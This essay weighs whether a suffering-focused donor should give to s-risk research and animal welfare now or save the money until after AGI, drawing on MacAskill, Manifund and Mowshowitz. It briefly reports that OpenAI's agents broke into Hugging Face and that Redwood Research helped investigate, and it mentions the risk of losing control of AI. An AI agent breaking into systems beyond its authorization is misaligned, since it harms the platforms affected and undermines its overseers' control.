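The legal standing of digital minds may stay open to change for longer, because legislators can amend a law, whereas nobody may be able to amend a superintelligence. Kulveit points out that future AIs might be owned like machines, owned more like slaves, or own themselves. Guive Assadi, interviewed in Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, has written in favour of giving AIs property rights. Mowshowitz says one purpose of this is to give AIs a stake in the legal system, and thinks AIs would find it very difficult to do business without property rights but would end up with all the capital if they had them.

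A suffering-focused donor should be wary of this proposal, since a right to own things doesn't protect against suffering. An AI with money could pay to create other minds and mistreat them, and if AIs accumulated most of the capital, her own fund would count for less. Laws against making digital minds suffer would serve her aims better. Money saved for the transition might help pass them, since by then legislators would have to take the question seriously. But developers can copy AI systems very quickly, so a large industry might depend on unprotected minds within a few years. Acting before that happens would probably be cheaper, as with cages on Africa's egg farms.

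Donors who save seem to have the most time to influence rules for space settlement. Millidge expects that surrounding the sun with structures that capture its energy will take at least centuries, and that settling the galaxy will take hundreds of thousands of years. But the rules could become hard to change much sooner. Trammell and Patel note that new technology may let owners keep productive capital in outer space, beyond any country's jurisdiction. Settlers who went there to avoid taxes would probably resist other rules as well.

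Enforcement also has to start early. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* imagined an inspection system that was reliable except that it let its builder hide a torture simulation. Once settlers are light years away, nobody on Earth can respond quickly to what they do. Any protection would therefore have to travel with them, and the best time to require it is before the first ships leave. Saved money still has a better chance of influencing these rules than of influencing AI training. But a donor who cares about them can give now, since CRS is already raising money for research on governing AI or space.

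These opportunities also depend on one another. If people lose control of AI, AIs may decide how digital minds are treated and what rules apply in space. A fund held for the later decisions is useful only if the earlier ones go reasonably well, which is another reason to put AI dispositions first.

### Which probability matters most

The table compares giving $1 to s-risk research now with saving it until after AGI, using illustrative numbers. One unit is the good that $1 given to research today does if the danger is real. The saved dollar has grown tenfold in every case where the donor still has it.

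| What happens after AGI | Chance | Give now | Save |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor is dead or loses the fund | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| Abundance ends the suffering | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Money buys goods but no influence | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| The fund grows but its share shrinks | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| The fund has influence and the rules are still open | 10% | 1 | 6 |
| **Expected value** | | **0.85** | **0.80** |

Giving now does no good in the abundance case because the suffering would have ended anyway. If the fund's share shrinks, each of the ten dollars does a tenth as much good as a dollar given today. In the most favourable case, each does six tenths as much, so the ten together do as much good as six dollars given today.

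Giving now is slightly better, but the result depends mostly on the chance that saved money still has influence while the rules are being decided. Moving one percentage point of probability to that case from the case where the donor loses the fund makes saving better. Moving 20 points between losing the fund and keeping it without influence doesn't change the result, because saving fails equally in both cases. Much of the debate about whether property rights will survive therefore doesn't matter for a donor focused on s-risks, since keeping her property helps only if it can still change important decisions.

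The payoff of 6 units is as much a guess as the 10 percent. If a saved dollar did only 3 units of good in the best case, she would need to put the chance of that case at about 22 percent for saving to be the better choice. If it did 20 units, about 3 percent would be enough. Both figures assume that any change in the chance of the best case is offset by an opposite change in the chance that she loses the fund. People who disagree about whether to save may therefore agree about the danger from AI and differ only over a small chance of a very large payoff.

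The calculation for present relief is different, because giving now does 1 unit of good in all five cases. A saved dollar can do good as long as relief is still for sale and the suffering continues. Money still buys goods in the last three cases, which have a combined probability of 55 percent. If the fund has grown tenfold and relief costs the same as today, saving does more good than giving now as long as the chance that the suffering persists in those cases, with nobody else relieving it, is above 18 percent. That is quite possible for farmed animals. But if the fund has earned only 5 percent a year for ten years, saving does less good even if the suffering is certain to persist, because the expected good is 0.55 × 1.63, or about 0.90 units. Saving to help animals therefore depends mainly on exceptional investment returns, while saving to reduce s-risks also depends on the money having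 influence.

On these numbers, the imaginary donor would give her s-risk money before AGI, starting with work on the dispositions of AI systems. She might save some for work on the treatment of digital minds or the rules for space, but only if she thought the chance that a fund her size would still have influence was clearly above one in ten. She would save money meant for animals only if she expected it to grow several times over and thought that animals would still need her help.

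## MacAskill's proposal to hold money for the intelligence explosion

Saving for animals pays off only with exceptional returns, and saving to reduce s-risks also requires that the money still has influence while people can change the rules. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson think a large donor can reasonably hope for both the returns and the influence. Both are senior research fellows at Forethought, and they argued on its podcast on 30 July 2026 that most philanthropic money should be given during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does AI research and progress becomes very fast. They think the case for saving is much weaker for small donors.

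The argument is at an early stage. Forethought calls the episode an informal conversation about research in progress. MacAskill's figure of 5 percent by the end of 2029 comes from a draft Forethought shared with Manifund and a few others. None of the newest papers listed under Forethought's *Our research* deals with when to donate.

### Why a large donor might wait

If returns of 10 to 100 times are available, saving can be worthwhile even when the money will probably not stay useful. Assuming a later dollar does as much good as one today, saving at a tenfold return does as much expected good as giving now if the money has a one-in-ten chance of staying useful. At a hundredfold return, the chance only has to be one in a hundred.

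MacAskill and Davidson also reject the assumption in Dickens and Cook's schedules that AGI is a deadline. People may still be making important decisions for months or years after AI takes over AI research. In a 2025 paper listed in *Our research*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and force a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions. Their examples include AI-enabled autocracy, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings who deserve moral consideration. All of these bear on s-risks, and a donor who has already spent everything can't pay anyone to work on them. But the paper also argues that people can't always leave such problems to future AI systems and should start preparing now.

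Slow hiring limits what a large donor can do today, as CLR's shortage of mentors illustrates. Once AI can fully replace human workers, a charity could grow by paying for computing. Forethought suggests using AI workers for "differential intellectual development", which means speeding up the fields that make other progress safer. The candidates include defences against biological weapons, information security and research into how AI systems work internally. Neglected theoretical subjects are also candidates, such as population ethics and social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

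Cheap intellectual work would also change relative prices. Patents, for example, let inventors charge high prices for years to recover the cost of research, which makes much less sense if AI can do the research for very little. Large institutions would take time to adjust, so a donor who adjusted faster might find what MacAskill and Davidson call "crazy philanthropic bargains", perhaps by developing drugs that companies had written off as too expensive to research. They also worry that only a small elite will have access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice, and discuss what it would take to avoid this.

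MacAskill doesn't want donors to stop giving in the meantime. He thinks good opportunities today might absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year. As Manifund quotes him, he divides the options into ordinary giving, investing, and spending now on things that will let donors give more, faster and better at the crucial time. He thinks this preparatory spending will often be the best option. Manifund partly agrees, but sees little difference between preparatory and ordinary giving, because most grants build up an organisation and teach the donor something.

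### Whether the returns will come

Anyone can buy shares in AI companies, so it would be reasonable to expect a tenfold return only if the market were badly wrong about AI. The commenter under Dickens's post who expected 50 to 100 percent a year from AI funds tried to show how the market could be that wrong. Suppose AI, robotics, semiconductors and their suppliers make up about 3 percent of the world's capital today and will make up the vast majority after an intelligence explosion. Shares in those industries would then return about thirtyfold, or 40 percent a year over ten years.

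The thirtyfold figure is calculated as if today's owners receive all of the growth. Industries also grow because new firms start up and existing firms sell new shares, and current shareholders get none of that growth unless they invest more. Millidge's landowners missed most of the wealth from factories and railways for a similar reason. Growth in the world's total capital would instead raise the figure.

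Dickens argued that winning shares tend to lag later, and he also cited evidence that mutual funds that beat the market tend to fall back to average. He said that anyone who expects AI shares to beat the market needs a reason to think their prices don't already reflect that expectation, but he didn't claim that they were a bad investment.

MacAskill and Davidson's reason is that markets don't seem to take transformative AI seriously. Recent prices make this harder to believe. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the shares opened at $111.50 and closed their third day at $87.64, 21 percent lower. A tenfold rise from that close would value the company at about $16 trillion, and a hundredfold rise at $158 trillion, more than the whole world now produces in a year.

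A valuation like that makes sense only in an economy that AI has already transformed. The biggest returns would therefore arrive late, when it is least certain that money will still matter. The tenfold return has a timing problem too. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace a company's research staff during 2027. If the explosion starts then, a donor who wants ten times her money two years from now needs her investments to grow by 216 percent a year.

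One commenter on Manifund's post argued that anyone who could reliably pick such investments should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street. The commenter holds as many AI investments as possible, but considers that very different from treating their returns as known. Manifund, whose case for giving now doesn't depend on low returns, conceded in reply that obvious choices such as Nvidia might well beat the market by a wide margin.

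### What other donors' money does to the sums

In an example from Manifund, a donor with $1 billion could give it this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until it has grown to $10 billion. But other people with AI wealth, who are waiting to give $100 billion a year, own the same kinds of shares, so by then they can give $1 trillion a year. Her $10 billion would be about 1 percent of the total. If her impact is proportional to her share of funding, waiting cuts it by a factor of fifty.

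The investment return doesn't affect this result. It multiplies her money and everyone else's by ten, so her share would be about 1 percent even with no return. Her share falls only because new donors start giving.

Manifund offers the proportional rule as a simple model, and the answer changes a lot under other assumptions. The table uses Manifund's sums to show how much good the donor adds if other donors give $1 billion this year and $1 trillion in the later year.

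| Good done by total funding | $1 billion now | $10 billion later | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to her share (Manifund) | 0.50 | 0.01 | now, by 50 times |
| Square root of the total | 0.41 | 0.16 | now, by 2.6 times |
| Proportional to the total | 1 | 10 | later, by 10 times |

With square-root returns, waiting would be better if AI labour made later funding more than 2.6 times as productive, which MacAskill would surely expect. It would also be better if everyone's AI investments grew about 70-fold or more. Manifund's rule suits cases where donors compete for something fixed, such as a politician's attention, but is poorly suited to cases where a donor buys something directly, such as a machine for stunning shrimps.

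The $100 billion a year is on the high side. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees held about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10 percent of that each year would come to $37 billion. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that she thought the figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. If Manifund's example used $37 billion, the later gift would be 2.6 percent of the total instead of 1 percent, and giving now would still be 19 times as good as giving later under the proportional rule.

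Donors might give much more slowly than that. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation from July, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that wealthy people have usually given away only 1 or 1.5 percent a year. He expected financial advisers to steer Anthropic's staff towards donor-advised funds, which have no required payout. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, was less worried. He thought that 10 percent a year was a reasonable guess for these donors and that existing donor-advised funds pay out around 20 percent on average.

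MacAskill's 5 percent by the end of 2029, counted from August 2026, is also about 1.5 percent a year. Manifund's 30 to 50 percent is about 9 to 15 percent a year, close to Ransohoff's assumption. If the big donors took MacAskill's advice, there would be little crowding before 2030 and a lot during the intelligence explosion, so a donor who wanted to avoid crowding should give before 2030.

Since the August exchange, Anthropic's listing has put a price on much of this money. Canelakes describes three sources:

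- Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion at $87.64 a share. The company hasn't said when the fund will pay out.
- About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme. They have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and the company would add about $53 billion in matching shares (both at $95 a share).
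- The seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their personal holdings, about $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

At the listing price, the three together are worth roughly $250 billion, if the founders keep their word. The fund can also grow faster than the shares. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund for every 50 percent rise in value above a baseline, reportedly the $83 listing price. If the shares reached $124.50, the fund could go from 5 to 7 percent of a company worth 50 percent more. The fund would then be worth 2.1 times as much as before, compared with 1.5 times for an ordinary shareholder's stake. Manifund's prediction that giving will outgrow investment returns would be true for at least this fund.

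Donors can't give much of the money yet. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. In the Asterisk conversation, Berger advised that donors who already have cash should probably spend faster, because they can fill the most cost-effective funding gaps now and fewer may remain later. He also wants to build organisations that can absorb the new money when it comes.

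### Learning, and what money can't hurry

Forethought reports MacAskill's worry that the whole argument might fail if giving well at scale depends on real-world learning that has to happen in sequence. For example, a thousand AI researchers can read everything ever written about a voting reform in an afternoon, but nobody can observe its effects on the next election until that election happens.

Manifund puts more emphasis on lead times. It argues that new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that donors need time to see which grants worked. A commenter on the forum copy of Manifund's post added that some projects involve physical delays, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. The commenter thought the world should prepare well before AGI arrives, because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics rise as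 AGI gets close.

Early money recently proved useful at a critical moment. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. The following July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW. If donors had kept such money invested until the break-in, they would have had more to spend, but there might have been no experienced team to help.

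### Staying true to the original aim

A donor who waits also has to trust whoever controls the money later. As a way to prevent value drift, Forethought discusses irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation whose constitution fixes its purpose. The Anthropic founders' pledges, by contrast, leave each founder free to change their plans.

The original aim has a 90 percent chance of surviving five years at Hoeijmakers's guess of 2 percent drift a year, and a 59 percent chance at the 10 percent that surveys suggested for individuals. Neither rate would cancel a tenfold return. But these rates come from ordinary years, and people may change their minds in response to events rather than the passage of time. If an intelligence explosion packs a century of change into a few years, a drift of 2 percent for each year's worth of change leaves only a 13 percent chance that the original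 aim survives. That is a guess about how drift works, but it seems more realistic than assuming that donors' values will drift at the normal rate while everything around them changes.

A constitution for a suffering-focused foundation would be hard to write. A broad purpose such as "reduce suffering" would let trustees with ordinary views use the money for almost any charity, while naming hens and laboratory animals might prevent the foundation from helping digital minds. The foundation would need trustees who share the donor's priorities and have some freedom to interpret them, which brings back part of the risk the constitution was meant to remove.

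MacAskill suggests that a donor could even have an aligned AI run a foundation. Manifund objects that waiting until AI is better, and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, sounds like letting AI take over. Manifund would rather spend while people still have some power and use AI for the tasks it can already do. A suffering-focused donor has a further reason for caution, since an AI could be well aligned with its developer, or with most people's values, and still not give suffering priority.

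### Leverage and AI shares

Zvi Mowshowitz calls the proposal "bonkers". In a passage that a commenter quotes under the Manifund post, he argues that by the time the money is ready, everyone may be dead or humanity may already have lost. If not, he expects that things will be going well, funding will be plentiful, and the points of highest leverage will have passed. He does not object to people saving for their own use or hedging across different futures.

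Carol N, who posted Manifund's essay on the forum, traced part of the disagreement to values. She wrote that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in quality, so aiming for the best of them is worth far more than preventing extinction. For someone with that view, the chance that everyone dies before the money is spent is a smaller objection to saving, and it might be clearer during the intelligence explosion how to steer toward the best futures.

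Suffering-focused donors also care a great deal about how futures with survivors differ, but they focus on the worst ones. Mowshowitz's alternatives leave out a future in which people or AIs flourish by their own standards while vast numbers of other beings suffer. Funding could be abundant in that future while hardly any of it goes to those beings, so money could still be scarce where such a donor wants to use it. But his point about leverage still holds if the decisions that led to the suffering were made before the donor spent anything.

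Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI speeds up the danger. This is true of money that goes directly to an AI company, such as the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in its listing. Someone who buys shares later pays another investor rather than the company, but helps hold up the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money and pay staff in shares. An investment of $100,000 is about a millionth of what Anthropic raised, so its effect is tiny. For a small donor, the harm from holding AI shares is therefore probably much less important than what she could have done with the money in the meantime, but a foundation with billions can't dismiss that harm so easily.

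Donors also have a financial reason to avoid AI shares. TNW points out that the next wave of money for AI safety will come from shares in the companies that the grantees examine, so a fall in AI valuations would shrink that funding. A donor whose savings were in AI shares would lose money just when other funders were cutting back, while a donor with other investments could help make up the shortfall. But she would give up the chance of a tenfold return, which is most of MacAskill's case for waiting.

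### Crowding in a very small field

Neither side was writing for suffering-focused donors, so applying their arguments to those donors requires inference. Most people with new AI wealth probably don't prioritize suffering above everything else, so the money that crowds out a typical AI safety donor may never reach CLR or CRS. A dollar saved for s-risk research could therefore keep its value much better than Manifund's example implies. On this point, MacAskill's argument suits s-risk donors better than most other donors.

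But the field is so small that a few new donors could meet its funding needs. CLR and CRS sought $600,000 or so, which is one dollar in every 67,000 of a $40 billion yearly flow. A single Anthropic employee could give that much. Crowding is therefore close to all or nothing. If no new donors appear, the field will still be short of money in five years, and a fund that had grown tenfold could cover everything the two charities asked for in 2026 for more than a year and a half. If one rich donor appears, a small donor's savings will hardly matter, while an earlier gift would have kept researchers in their jobs until the large one arrived. Forethought's warning that too much money can attract grifters or distort a field applies strongly to a field with about a dozen staff, which is another reason to help it prepare first.

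New donors would have more effect on decisions that affect everyone. A suffering-focused donor who wants to influence how developers train AI, or what rules govern space, competes for attention with people who have thousands of times as much money. Some of them may want to fill space with as many happy beings as possible, even at the risk of terrible suffering. Others will help her without sharing her outlook. In a paper listed in *Our research*, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, CLR's former interim research director, propose that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligence to enforce a narrow universal code. One reason they give is that a distant colony could otherwise create astronomical suffering that nobody could stop. They recognise drawbacks, including lock-in and pervasive surveillance.

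S-risk research seems well suited to MacAskill's AI workforce, since much of it is armchair work of the kind he wants AI to speed up. If AI did the work of CRS's three full-time people for a hundredth of their $200,000 yearly cost, $1 million could buy 1,500 researcher-years. But at that price almost anyone could fund the research, so money would no longer limit it. The field would depend on someone caring enough to ask the questions, and on people in power acting on the answers. Funding the work CRS and CLR do now to build that kind of support is close to the preparatory spending that MacAskill himself often ranks first.

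Present suffering is different, because more of the new donors may want to relieve it. According to Pollard, nonprofits hope to attract Anthropic employees to causes from global health to animal welfare. The best opportunities might be funded quickly, but a later donor would still find something to fund. Suppose a dollar of animal relief does half as much good after the new money arrives, and there is a 55 percent chance that such relief can still be funded and is still needed. With a tenfold return, a saved dollar does on average 10 × 0.5 × 0.55, or 2.75 times as much good as one given today. With a 5 percent annual return for ten years, it does 0.45 times as much. This donor's choice therefore depends more on the returns she expects than on crowding. The specialised AI funds with the best records are hard to get into for anyone who isn't very wealthy.

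MacAskill's argument for waiting applies mainly to donors with more money than today's charities can use well, and the imaginary donor isn't one of them. She would give her s-risk money to CLR and CRS now, preferably before Anthropic's employees can sell their shares in the spring. If she is convinced that AI investments will grow tenfold and that animals will still need help afterwards, she could save some of the money meant for animals, but she shouldn't do so just because AI shares have had a few good years.
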